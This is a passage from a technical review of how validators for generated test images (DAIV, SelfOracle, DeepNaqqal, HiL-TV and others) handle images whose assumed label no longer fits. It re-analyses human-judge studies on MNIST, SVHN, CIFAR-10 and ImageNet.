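The problem also affects a standard test on colour photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to resist pixel changes of up to 8/255. The best one still gave the original label for 74% of the attacked images, a record at the time. They showed people some of the images it had labelled differently, and estimated from this small study that the original label no longer fits about 10% of all attacked images. If nearly all of those are among the 26% that the classifier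 labelled differently, more than a third of its recorded failures have a wrong label.

Bartoldson and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which attacks on a classifier fooled people more easily if the classifier had been trained to resist such attacks. This is to be expected if a search can no longer find mistakes in the classifier and has to change what the picture shows.

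## How many wrong labels passed the validators in studies with human judges?

Counting the wrong labels that a validator accepts requires running it on generated images and asking people what those images show. Riccio and Tonella did both in their 2022 study, and their results imply that each of the two validators accepted roughly three quarters or more of the wrongly labelled images. Most other studies with human judges didn't run a validator, but they give an idea of how common wrong labels are.

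### The comparison with 220 judges

Riccio and Tonella tested five generators, each of which had to produce images that a classifier got wrong. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations search inside a generative model, and DeepJanus edits outlines. The assumed label was always "5" for MNIST and for the house numbers in SVHN, and always "pizza" for ImageNet. Each generator made 100 images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which made none for ImageNet because it had no workable model of photographs.

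Two judges from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, looked at each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten classes or said that the image didn't show a digit of that kind. For ImageNet, they chose among the expected class, the class the classifier had given, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". Each survey included one image with an obvious answer, and Riccio and Tonella accepted only workers who got it right.

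The table below excludes images on which the two judges disagreed. The "valid" column is a share of the remaining images, and the last column is a share of the valid ones.

| Images | Generator | DAIV accepts | SelfOracle accepts | Judges agreed | Valid | Kept the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 93% | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
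| MNIST | Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 94% | 99% | 54% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 68% | 77% | 79% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 73% | 96% | 50% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 74% | 90% | 9% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 75% | 81% | 46% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 76% | 61% | 9% |
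| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 50% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A second table in the paper gives the decisions as counts, which don't quite match the first table for DLFuzz's digits. SelfOracle accepts 85% of them in the first table, but in the second it accepts all 99 on which the judges agreed. The counts below are based on the second table and the label rates in the first.

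### Sinvad's house numbers

Both validators accepted all 100 of Sinvad's house numbers. The judges agreed on 74 of these and considered 67 valid, but only 6 of the 67 still showed a 5, as labelled. The other 61 had the wrong label, and all of them passed. In one example from the paper, the judges saw a 1.

The result for MNIST is less extreme. The judges agreed on 96 of Sinvad's digits and could read all of them, but 40 no longer showed a 5. SelfOracle accepted all 96. DAIV rejected two, so it let through at least 38 of the 40 label errors.

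When a validator accepts a whole batch, it also accepts every wrong label in the batch. This happened with other generators too. SelfOracle accepted all 93 readable digits from Feature Perturbations, including 43 with the wrong label. Both validators accepted all 70 readable house numbers from DLFuzz, including 35 with the wrong label. On ImageNet, only 3 of the 64 valid images had wrong labels, and both validators accepted every image.

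Riccio and Tonella don't find the high acceptance rates surprising, since a generative model has learned the distribution that the validator checks. For MNIST and SVHN, Sinvad makes its images with a VAE, so another VAE trained on the same collection should be able to rebuild them well. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad did so badly on house numbers because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the model's internal values within the range seen in training. But even with that safeguard, fewer than half of the valid house numbers from Feature Perturbations kept their label.

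Chance could account for only a little of the 9%, since the usual 95% confidence interval for 6 images out of 67 runs from about 4% to 18%. The 26 images that Riccio and Tonella discarded could change the figure more. But even if all 26 had been correctly labelled fives, only about a third of Sinvad's valid house numbers would have kept their label.

A more serious doubt is whether the judges could read the house numbers reliably. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, often blurred, and sometimes include part of a neighbouring digit. DLFuzz makes only faint changes, which should hardly ever turn a 5 into something else, yet half of its valid house numbers didn't look like a 5 to the judges. The judges may have misread them, or some of the original photographs may have been unclear. Riccio and Tonella don't report how the judges did on unaltered house numbers, so it's hard to say how many of the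 label errors the generators caused. The judges saw a 5 in far fewer of Sinvad's valid house numbers than DLFuzz's, so most of Sinvad's label errors are probably real.

Across all the generators and collections, the judges agreed on 914 images and found 819 of them valid. Of these, 282 had the wrong label. The paper doesn't list the validators' decisions for each image, but the counts imply that SelfOracle accepted between 233 and 240 of the 282 (83% to 85%) and DAIV accepted between 207 and 240 (73% to 85%).

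Most of the label errors that SelfOracle rejected, and many of those that DAIV rejected, came from one batch of house numbers generated by DeepJanus. DeepJanus draws house numbers as black-and-white outlines, which look nothing like colour photographs, so DAIV rejected all of them and SelfOracle rejected all but one. These rejections removed 42 label errors, but also the four images in the batch with the right label.

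### What the 78% agreement measures

Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people on 78% of the images. Their conference slides split this into 75% for DAIV and 82% for SelfOracle. The formula is

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

where TP counts images that both the validator and the judges consider valid, TN those that both consider invalid, FP those that only the validator accepts, and FN those that only the judges accept. The assumed label doesn't appear anywhere in it. A clean 6 filed as "5" counts as a correct decision if the validator accepts it, so all 61 of Sinvad's mislabelled house numbers *raise* the validators' accuracy.

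The figure isn't especially high as a measure of validity either. According to the slides, people considered 88% of the images valid, so a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, more often than DAIV or SelfOracle did.

The judges found 95 invalid images. SelfOracle rejected 29 of these, all house numbers from DeepJanus, a batch in which it rejected nearly every image. It accepted all 65 invalid images from the other batches, and DAIV rejected 10 of those 65. On this evidence, the two validators also did little to spare people from looking through unreadable images, which validators are supposed to do.

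### Good digits that the validators rejected

The validators also rejected images that a tester would want to keep. DLFuzz's digits have some background noise, but the judges could read all 99 on which they agreed, and 98 still showed a 5. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99, so it discarded at least 58 true failures. SelfOracle rejected none, according to the same table.

Both validators did worse than chance on DeepXplore's digits. The judges considered 75 of them valid and 18 invalid. DAIV rejected 65 of the valid ones and SelfOracle rejected 60, while both accepted all 18 invalid ones. Riccio and Tonella mention that DeepXplore's lighting effect turned some digits almost completely white or black. They don't explain why such pictures passed, but a nearly uniform picture is probably easy for a VAE to rebuild.

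Some of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures were incoherent patchworks that the judges didn't recognise as real objects, but both validators accepted them. This was the opposite of the problem with the noisy digits.

The paper suggests training validators on images with faint noise added, so that they stop rejecting digits for their background. This could well lead them to accept DLFuzz's digits, but it wouldn't help them catch label errors and might let a few more through.

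### Does filtering leave a larger share of correct labels?

A tester might still hope that a validator removes more bad labels than good ones. Riccio and Tonella don't calculate this, but their two results tables contain enough for a rough estimate. Let vᵢ be the number of valid images from generator i that the validator accepts, and let rᵢ be the share of that generator's valid images that kept their label. If the accepted images keep their labels at the generator's average rate, the share of correct labels after filtering is

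Σvᵢrᵢ / Σvᵢ

On MNIST, DAIV accepted 10 valid images from DeepXplore, 40 from DLFuzz, 94 from Sinvad, 85 from Feature Perturbations and 92 from DeepJanus. Multiplying each count by that generator's rate of correct labels gives about 235 correct labels among 321 images, or 73%.

| Valid images that kept their label | No filter | After DAIV | After SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.9% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
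| SVHN | 38.6% | 39.1% | 43.9% |

On MNIST, filtering slightly lowers the share of correct labels. DAIV mostly removes noisy digits from DeepXplore and DLFuzz, whose labels are nearly always right, and keeps the clean digits from Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, whose labels are wrong almost half the time. This doesn't depend on the assumption about average rates, because even if DAIV had rejected as many wrongly labeled images as the counts allow, only about 76% of the remaining labels would have been correct.

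On house numbers, DAIV makes hardly any difference to label quality. It rejects all of DeepJanus's images, whose labels were among the worst, but also 31 of the 52 valid images from DeepXplore, whose labels were the best. SelfOracle does better because it rejects only one of those 52.

These changes depend on which generators are pooled. With Sinvad alone, SelfOracle accepts every valid digit and house number, so the share of correct labels stays at 58% for digits and 9% for house numbers.

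Riccio and Tonella suggest combining the methods. A generative model would produce new images, a validator would screen them, and a pixel-changing tool such as DLFuzz would then make faint changes to the images that passed. This would give more varied tests than DLFuzz does on its own. But somebody would have to check the labels of the passing images first, because every image made from a 6 labelled "5" would also be labelled "5".

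### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models

Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use different search methods as well as different generative models, so the 2022 results can't show which kind of model preserves labels best. In their 2024 benchmark, Maryam and colleagues used the same genetic algorithm with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on five tasks: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet classes "teddy bear" and "pizza". Two people judged each misclassified image, and 364 people took part.

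Maryam and colleagues used no automatic validators, citing the 2022 study's finding that these overlook the label. Their figures therefore show how many label errors there were, but not how many a validator would have missed.

The table shows how many valid images kept their label, out of the total number of valid images, for both starting sizes of the search step.

| Task | Starting step | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
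|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small | 2 of 2 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 20 |
| MNIST | Large | 36 of 73 | 42 of 67 | 12 of 35 |
| SVHN | Small | 7 of 17 | 5 of 11 | 15 of 26 |
| SVHN | Large | 8 of 26 | 15 of 30 | 4 of 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 5 of 17 | 4 of 21 | 29 of 47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 4 of 12 | 5 of 22 | 37 of 54 |
| Teddy bear | Small | 9 of 11 | 23 of 63 | 39 of 79 |
| Teddy bear | Large | 9 of 14 | 23 of 71 | 46 of 82 |
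| Pizza | Small | 21 of 23 | 36 of 77 | 65 of 70 |
| Pizza | Large | 15 of 20 | 44 of 86 | 63 of 73 |

In total, 634 of 1,177 valid images (54%) kept their label. The searches had reported 1,819 misclassified images, so the judges confirmed about 35% of them as true failures. The judges found the rest invalid or wrongly labeled, or disagreed about them.

On MNIST with the larger step, the VAE kept the label in 49% of cases and the GAN in 63%. These rates are close to those for Sinvad (58%), which also uses a VAE, and Feature Perturbations (54%), which also uses a GAN, even though the search algorithms differ. The 2022 MNIST figures are therefore less likely to be a fluke of two particular tools.

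The diffusion model did much better on photographs than on digits. With the larger step, the judges agreed that all 73 of its misclassified pizza images were valid, and 63 of them still showed a pizza. For handwritten digits, the same kind of model produced fewer valid images than the other two, and only about a third of those had the right label. Maryam and colleagues think this kind of model does poorly on small, simple pictures because they aren't complex enough for the diffusion process.

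Within a single task, validity was also a poor guide to whether an image had kept its label. With the larger step, the judges considered 94% of the diffusion model's teddy bears valid, but only 56% of those valid images still looked like teddy bears, so the other 44% had the wrong label.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm label preservation. The pooled share of correct labels fell only from 55% to 53%, but individual results varied much more. For house numbers from the diffusion model, for example, the share fell from 58% to 18%, though these percentages are uncertain because they are based on just 26 and 22 valid images.

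The paper also reports that the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times more labels than the GAN on CIFAR-10. The counts are 37 and 5, so 32 is the difference between them, and the ratio is about 7.

### XMutant's digits

The other study that used both a validator and human judges is *XMutant*, by Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2026). Their tool edits the outline of a digit, as DeepJanus does, but chooses where to edit by using a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the classifier's answer, so it can fool the classifier with fewer edits. They ran SelfOracle on the misclassified digits and asked ten people to look at 200 of them and name each digit or say that it was unrecognisable.

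SelfOracle accepted about 95% of XMutant's digits. The judges recognised a digit about 90% of the time, but it matched the assumed label only about 70% of the time. If both rates are shares of all answers, as the description suggests, about one answer in five named a different digit. The roughly 5% of images that SelfOracle rejected could include at most about a quarter of these label errors.

This estimate is rough because the figures come from curves in a graph, and the judges saw only a sample of the images that SelfOracle checked. SelfOracle's threshold is also unclear. The paper gives its false-alarm rate as 0.05% and says this matches the 2022 study, but Riccio and Tonella give 0.01% there. The paper then calls 95% the validity threshold, which would mean a false-alarm rate of 5%.

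As the number of random edits increased, SelfOracle accepted fewer of DeepJanus's digits, and the judges found fewer of them valid and correctly labelled. A digit distorted by many random edits tends to look unlike the training data and to lose its class, so in this case an OOD detector does remove some label errors. Fewer than about 70% of DeepJanus's digits kept their label here, compared with 93% of its valid digits in 2022. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 edits and used a simplified version without DeepJanus's own search.

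### Results for photographs in 2026

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) introduces HyNeA, which adjusts a small network attached to a diffusion model instead of searching through latent codes at random. The tests covered ten ImageNet classes, including goldfish, several kinds of shark, and pizza. People rated each image's realism from 1 to 5 and separately answered "yes", "no", or "unsure" to whether it showed the original class.

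| Tool | Kept the label | Realism, from 0 to 1 | "Unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA (diffusion) | 79% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| GIFTbench (diffusion) | 46% | 0.44 | 7.5% |
| Mimicry (GAN) | 29% | 0.39 | 7.5% |

GIFTbench recombines and alters latent codes much as the 2024 benchmark did, and Mimicry mixes the codes of two classes. Even with photographs and fairly modern generators, about a fifth of the best tool's images no longer clearly showed their class.

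The three tools ranked in the same order on realism and label preservation. The tool with the most realistic images also had the fewest label problems, which is some support for using resemblance as a guide. In a separate comparison of HyNeA's settings, the FID correlated closely with people's realism ratings (rank correlation 0.82). But that comparison didn't cover labels, and agreement across three tools doesn't mean that realism can identify the mislabelled images within a batch.

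The samples were tiny. Each of two surveys showed one image per class and tool, which makes 20 images each for HyNeA and Mimicry and 4 for GIFTbench. One survey had 11 usable responses and the other had 9. Agreement among the judges was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The question named the original class, so a "no" could mean that the image showed another class or nothing recognisable.

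In a study by Merabishvili and colleagues, two assessors saw each misclassified image with the name of its original class and answered yes or no to whether it was a valid example of that class. Without any restriction on the GAN's latent codes, they said yes to 11 of 25 MNIST digits (44%). Pulling the codes towards the middle of their range raised this to as much as 80%. The restriction clearly helped, but here too we can't tell from a single yes-or-no question whether it prevented unreadable digits or wrong labels.

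### Earlier attacks with fewer label errors

Some older studies found far fewer label errors. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) used a GAN that takes the desired class as an input, and searched its latent space for images that a classifier would get wrong. The search also had to stay near its starting code and find images that a second classifier still assigned to the requested class. They hoped that the two classifiers would make different mistakes, so that the second would keep the image in the requested class.

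Five people labelled each image, or chose "N/A" if it didn't show any class, and the majority decided. Song and colleagues also had people label real MNIST digits the same way, and 99.6% of the majority votes were right. The 2022 study has no such control for house numbers.

One study generated 1,000 images of each digit against each of two classifiers with mathematical guarantees against small pixel changes. People saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. In further tests, the search had to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer. People saw the intended class in 85.2% of these images for MNIST, 84.2% for house numbers, and 91.1% for photographs of faces labelled as male or female. The results don't separate the remaining images into label errors and images that people couldn't assign to any class.

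The MNIST averages don't show the large differences between digits. Against the first classifier, the judges still saw 96.8% of the eights as eights, but only 48.3% of the ones as ones. Against the second, the figures were 96.3% and 57.3%.

*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports even better results. Three people labelled each of 4,800 altered images, which showed ten kinds of scene and two kinds of object, and 99.2% of the majority votes matched the intended class. The rate was 99.7% when the attack changed the noise that the generator uses for fine detail, and 98.7% when it changed the style, which has coarser effects. Like DLFuzz's results on MNIST, this suggests that labels usually stay correct when the picture changes little.

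These results are evidence against any general claim that generated images have unreliable labels. Label errors can be rare enough to ignore for some purposes when the generator is well trained and the search is tightly controlled. But testers can't tell from a validator whether errors are that rare, since Sinvad's house-number images had a perfect acceptance rate.

### How far the figures generalise

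The 2022 study used only one class per collection, and Song and colleagues' results for separate digits show why that matters. If Song and colleagues had tested only ones, they would have reported that about half of the images kept their label, and if they had tested only eights, nearly all. Riccio and Tonella's 58% for Sinvad on MNIST is for fives, which may change class more or less easily than other digits. The benchmark by Maryam and colleagues includes all ten classes for its three smaller collections, but only two of the thousand in ImageNet.

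The ImageNet samples in the 2022 study are too small to support much of a conclusion. Sinvad's 83%, for example, comes from five images out of six, which is compatible with a true rate between about 44% and 97%. Choosing from a short list of answers may also have helped the judges, who may be more likely to find a pizza in a strange picture if "pizza" is one of the options than if they have to come up with the word themselves.

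Discarding the images that judges disagreed on probably affects the published rates in both directions. Judges are most likely to disagree about images halfway between two digits, so the rates describe the clearer images. Some of the discarded images would have been label errors by any reasonable standard, and others would have been difficult but correctly labelled fives. For house numbers, the discarded images made up between 24% and 32% of each generator's output.

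For nearly all of these rates, the judges saw only images that a classifier had "failed", so the rates describe failures and not everything that a generator produces. The share of wrong labels among all generated images can be much lower. In the earlier example of a classifier with a 1% error rate, only about 0.7% of the generated digits would have to change class for label errors to make up 42% of the reported failures, which is the rate the judges found for Sinvad on MNIST. The 42% matters to an engineer who investigates failures, but someone who adds every generated image to a training set would add wrong labels at a rate closer to 0.7%.

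The generators in the 2022 study date from 2017 to 2021, and the diffusion model in the 2024 benchmark dates from 2022. Newer models make better pictures, which should reduce the number of invalid images but would also make mislabelled images look more convincing. None of the studies above ran DAIV or SelfOracle on images from a diffusion model.

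## Do validators trained on human judgement catch wrong labels?

DAIV, SelfOracle and Deep SVDD learn from real images. A validator can instead learn from people's verdicts on generated images, which brings it closer to people's idea of a valid image. But it learns to catch wrong labels only if the verdicts are about labels. DeepNaqqal, the most thoroughly tested validator of this kind, learns from verdicts that aren't about labels.

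### How DeepNaqqal works

DeepNaqqal is an image classifier with two classes, valid and invalid. Maryam and colleagues trained a separate one for each image collection, using Riccio and Tonella's images and their judges' verdicts. The older benchmark had only 80 ImageNet pictures, so they generated 480 and recruited 96 more judges. The new judges could choose "pizza", any of the eight classes that the classifier under test most often gave instead, "another real-world object" or "no real-world objects". Only the last answer made an image invalid. As before, images on which the two judges disagreed were dropped, leaving 478 digits and 366 house numbers.

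The program records each verdict as 1 for valid or 0 for invalid, and sets aside 30% of the images for testing. It keeps the mix of generators and verdicts the same in both parts.

Invalid images are rare, so the program next adds altered copies of the training images. It groups the images by generator and verdict, and tops up any group with fewer than 100 images. The copies are slightly cropped, rotated or changed in colour and sharpness, and they get the same verdict as the original. The program keeps a copy only if the classifier under test still predicts a label other than the assumed one.

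Maryam and colleagues started with VGG-16, a network already trained to recognise ImageNet objects. They replaced its last layer with a two-way output and trained only the new layer. This approach, called transfer learning, needs far fewer examples than training a whole network. They ran the procedure seven times and averaged the results.

The program uses the assumed label only to decide whether an altered copy still counts as misclassified. A clear image of a 6 labelled "5" meets that condition easily, because a good classifier will classify it as a 6. The program can therefore add several altered copies of a mislabelled image to the training set, all marked valid.

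### Agreement with people

Accuracy in the table is the share of test images on which a validator agrees with the judges about validity. LLaVA, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 are language models that also accept images as input.

| Validator | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 0.980 | 0.859 | 0.961 |
| DAIV | 0.677 | 0.701 | 0.947 |
| SelfOracle | 0.834 | 0.759 | 0.939 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.684 |
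| LLaVA | 0.667 | 0.610 | 0.867 |
| GPT-4o | 0.777 | 0.682 | 0.896 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.782 | 0.752 | 0.922 |

DeepNaqqal comes first on all three collections. It beats the best rival by 14.6 percentage points on MNIST (SelfOracle), 6.7 on house numbers (Deep SVDD) and 1.4 on ImageNet (DAIV). The paper's text gives the lead on house numbers as "up to 0.8%", which doesn't match its table.

The pretrained network matters most for house numbers. A smaller network with the same design as the classifier under test reached 0.972 on MNIST but only 0.769 on house numbers, slightly below Deep SVDD.

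Deep SVDD scores 0.684 on ImageNet in the main comparison, but it scored between 0.761 and 1.000 when Maryam and colleagues tested the validators on each of the four generators separately. This is puzzling because Deep SVDD learns nothing from generated images, so its accuracy shouldn't depend much on how they are divided up. The other validators' scores differ far less between the two tests. Until someone explains the gap, 0.684 is weak evidence that Deep SVDD fails on photographs.

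In that second test, Maryam and colleagues trained DeepNaqqal on the images from every generator except one, then tested it on images from the one left out. This is closer to practice, since a tester may well use a generator that didn't exist when the judges gave their verdicts. With DLFuzz left out, DeepNaqqal accepted all 99 of DLFuzz's readable digits, including the 59 that DAIV had rejected, so a tester who switched from DAIV to DeepNaqqal would keep dozens of true failures.

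### The score for accepting everything

As in the 2022 study, these accuracies look less impressive compared with the accuracy of accepting every image, which is 0.960 for MNIST (459 of 478) and 0.809 for house numbers (296 of 366).

On MNIST, every validator in the table except DeepNaqqal scores below this baseline, and DeepNaqqal beats it by only two points. The test portion contains about 143 digits, only about six of them invalid, so two points is roughly three images. On house numbers, DeepNaqqal's advantage is five points. The ImageNet baseline is probably about 0.95, if DAIV again accepted every image, as it did in 2022.

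The baseline explains some of the scores in the left-out test. The first column of figures below is calculated from the counts in the 2022 study, and the other columns show Maryam and colleagues' results for house numbers.

| Generator left out | Accept everything | DeepNaqqal | DAIV | SelfOracle | Deep SVDD | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 0.765 | 0.868 | 0.456 | 0.750 | 0.691 | 0.765 |
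| DLFuzz | 0.959 | 0.849 | 0.959 | 0.959 | 0.959 | 0.822 |
| Sinvad | 0.905 | 0.826 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Feature Perturbations | 0.813 | 0.817 | 0.800 | 0.813 | 0.813 | 0.773 |
| DeepJanus | 0.605 | 0.737 | 0.395 | 0.382 | 0.605 | 0.645 |
| Average | 0.810 | 0.819 | 0.703 | 0.762 | 0.795 | 0.766 |

On Sinvad's house numbers, DAIV, SelfOracle and Deep SVDD all score 0.905. The judges found 67 of these 74 images valid, so a validator that accepted every image would score 67/74, which is also 0.905. The 2022 counts confirm that DAIV and SelfOracle accepted all 74. Deep SVDD probably did too. It could have got the same score by rejecting a few invalid images and the same number of valid ones, but its score also matches the accept-everything baseline for three other generators, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

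DeepNaqqal helps with some unfamiliar generators. On house numbers, it beats the baseline of accepting every image by about 10 points on DeepXplore and 13 on DeepJanus, the two generators that produced the largest shares of invalid images. But it falls 11 points below the baseline on DLFuzz and 8 on Sinvad, where it must have rejected valid images. On average it is one point ahead. On MNIST, DeepNaqqal averages 0.960 over the five generators, and the baseline averages 0.959.

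A fairer report would give separate error rates for accepting bad images and rejecting good ones. *VisionFoundry* (2026) does this for an automatic verifier of synthetic training images. People checked 140 of the images. The verifier accepted 1 of the 31 bad ones (3.2%) and rejected 10 of the 109 good ones (9.2%). A verifier that accepted everything would have had error rates of 100% and 0%, so the separate rates clearly distinguish the two verifiers. The 3.2% is very uncertain, though, because there were only 31 bad images, and the true rate could be as high as 17%.

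### Valid images with wrong labels

DeepNaqqal's accuracy, like the 78% agreement in the 2022 study, counts accepting a clean image of a 6 labelled "5" as correct. DeepNaqqal has learned to accept such images because the human judges marked them "valid". *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) lists DeepNaqqal among methods that do not address the expected answer for a generated input.

Of the 296 house numbers the judges called valid, about 182 no longer showed a 5, so most of DeepNaqqal's examples of a good house number have the wrong label. A future version that agreed with the judges on every image would remove all 70 invalid house numbers, which would raise the share of true failures in the batch from 31% to 39%, but it would keep every one of the label errors.

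For Sinvad alone, a useful filter would score badly on this measure. Only 6 of its 74 house numbers were valid and correctly labelled. A filter that kept those six and rejected the rest would be ideal for a tester, but its accuracy would be 13/74, or 0.176, because 61 of the rejected images had wrong labels but were valid according to the judges.

The judges chose which digit each image showed, but the program reduced their answers to valid or invalid. The original answers could have trained a network to tell whether an image still shows a 5, although that network would have been useless for images labelled as other digits.

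Checking validity on its own can still be justified. Maryam and colleagues argue that failures on invalid images inflate test results and give engineers little to act on, and that manual inspection doesn't scale. Riccio and Tonella recommend combining validity checks with generators that have built-in mechanisms to preserve labels. On this view, DeepNaqqal handles validity but not label preservation, so it would be a mistake to treat its 98% as the share of reported failures that are real.

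### Language models as judges of validity

Maryam and colleagues showed the three language models one image at a time, gave them a definition of validity for the collection, and asked for a verdict. They included no examples, because in preliminary tests the models had repeated the verdicts from the examples regardless of the image. They also set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

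The models often rejected digits that people could read. GPT-5.1 accepted only 26 of DLFuzz's 99 readable digits, and GPT-4o accepted 46. LLaVA accepted 95, but agreed with the judges on only 32% of the digits from Feature Perturbations, nearly all of which were valid. GPT-5.1 did best on DeepXplore's digits, scoring 0.849, slightly above DeepNaqqal's 0.843 in the left-out test.

Maryam and colleagues suspect that small pictures like these are rare in the models' training data. The instructions may also have contributed, because the paper describes the models' task as deciding whether an image is a *plausible* instance of the domain, which is closer to judging realism than validity. A model may well judge a 5 with grey noise behind it implausible, even if it could easily read the digit.

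GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5.1 (2025) have been superseded. *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but no one seems to have repeated the validity comparison with models of that generation. The nearest figure in *VRIQ* is for GPT-5.2, which agreed with people on 92.8% of 1,045 verdicts, but it was judging whether written descriptions of the puzzles were accurate. GPT-5.1's scores of 0.782 and 0.752 therefore don't establish the limit of what language models can do here.

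A newer model given the same instructions would still pass images with wrong labels, because the instructions don't mention the assumed label. Prompting the model to classify the image would be a different check.

### Comparing an image with its original

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* presents HiL-TV, which evaluates a pair of images, an original and its altered version. Unlike DeepNaqqal, HiL-TV has an original image whose class is already known.

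HiL-TV computes 13 numbers for each pair. Some compare pixels, such as the mean squared error and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares patterns and edges and equals 1 for identical images. Others compare features from a pretrained network. One of the 13 is the VAE reconstruction error of the altered image. Using pairs that people have marked, a simple classifier, such as a random forest, learns to predict from these numbers whether a pair is valid.

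It then uses active learning, in which people label only the cases the program can't settle. The program accepts every prediction whose confidence is above a chosen level. When none of the remaining pairs reach that level, a person marks a small random batch of them, the classifier retrains on all the marks so far, and the cycle repeats until no pairs are left.

The researchers tested HiL-TV on two collections of image pairs. The first came from a company that inspects power lines in South Korea and wanted to know how well its software would work in Canadian weather. A diffusion model added rain, fog or snow to 847 photographs, and 6,493 of the resulting pairs had usable verdicts. The second had 1,574 pairs based on CIFAR-10 photographs, altered by changing the brightness or contrast or by adding frost or JPEG compression.

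HiL-TV averaged 97.0% accuracy with the same amount of human labelling as two methods that each use a single measure. Using all 13 measures added 4.6 percentage points over the better of those methods, which uses visual information fidelity, and active learning added another 7.5.

| Collection | Valid pairs | Labelled by people for 96% accuracy | Labelled by people for 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
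| Power lines | 54.2% | 19.5% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 48.8% | 82.1% |

The accuracies in this table include the pairs that people labelled, which automatically count as correct. The 96% on CIFAR-10 therefore means that the program was correct on roughly 92% of the pairs it decided itself, compared with about 81% for accepting every pair. On the power-line images, it was correct on 95% of the pairs it decided, compared with only about 54% for accepting every pair. This is much stronger evidence that the validator works than any of the MNIST results.

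Reconstruction error, which DAIV and SelfOracle depend on, had almost no correlation with the human verdicts (0.02 for the power-line images and −0.09 for CIFAR-10). The researchers think the VAE's design didn't suit the power-line images.

### Could the comparison reveal a change of class?

In both collections, the verdicts depended partly on whether the image kept its label. Company experts rejected a snowy picture if a cracked insulator in the original no longer looked cracked, or if a sound one now seemed damaged. For CIFAR-10, people sorted the original and altered images into cars and everything else, and a pair was valid if both images got the same answer. So HiL-TV was learning something close to label preservation.

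This was an easy version of the problem, however, because frost and compression can hide a car but can hardly turn it into a ship. If a cat had become a dog, the pair would have been valid because both counted as "not car". People also had at most 200 milliseconds to view each picture, so some of the changed answers may have been mistakes. In the power-line collection, lost defects were grouped with blur, distortion and invented objects, and the results don't show how many of the lost defects HiL-TV caught.

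Most of the 13 numbers measure how much an image has changed, which is a poor guide to whether its class has changed. For CIFAR-10, the best single measure was a distance between network features, and its correlation with the verdicts was only −0.28.

Merabishvili and colleagues used a comparison of this kind, but didn't train it on human verdicts. Their program kept a misclassified image only if it was similar enough to its source image, with a threshold of 0.95 for SSIM and a limit on pixel distance. All 25 unrestricted MNIST digits had passed this filter, but the assessors accepted only 11 of them. For CIFAR-10, the assessors rejected between 32% and 48%, depending on the setting. Similarity to the source therefore didn't guarantee that an image was a recognisable example of the original class.

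A classifier trained on pairs in which fives had become sixes might do better, particularly with features from a network that can tell digits apart, but nobody has tested HiL-TV on such pairs. HiL-TV also needs an original with a trustworthy label, which a tester doesn't have when a GAN or diffusion model creates the starting image from scratch.

Duan and colleagues test programs that answer questions about pictures, where altering the picture can change the right answer. Their judge is a language model that receives the altered version, with the original input and its known answer as a reference. It first decides whether the old answer still holds, without seeing the tested program's reply, and then decides whether the reply is wrong. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the suspected failures. People who checked a sample of the confirmed failures agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of them, depending on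 the experiment. They didn't check the failures the judge rejected, so the number of real failures among those is unknown.

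## Which checks can catch a wrong label, and what do they cost?

A check that catches a clean 6 labeled "5" has to estimate p(5|x), the probability that the image x shows a 5. The classifier under test predicted a different class from the label for every image in the failure log, so the tester needs an estimate from another source: people, a second classifier, a model that compares images with text, or a statistical method called confident learning.

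### Checking the density class by class

The smallest change to an existing validator is to train one VAE per class and score each image with the VAE for its assumed label. A VAE trained only on 5s should reconstruct a 6 badly, so this score depends on the assumed label, unlike an ordinary validator's.

Such a check estimates p(x|5) instead of p(x). The earlier example had two classes on a line, with A centred at −2 and B at +2. There, a check for A that rejects 5% of real As accepts values from about −3.96 to −0.04, so it rejects the point at 2, which the ordinary validator accepted. Only about 2% of real Bs labelled A would pass.

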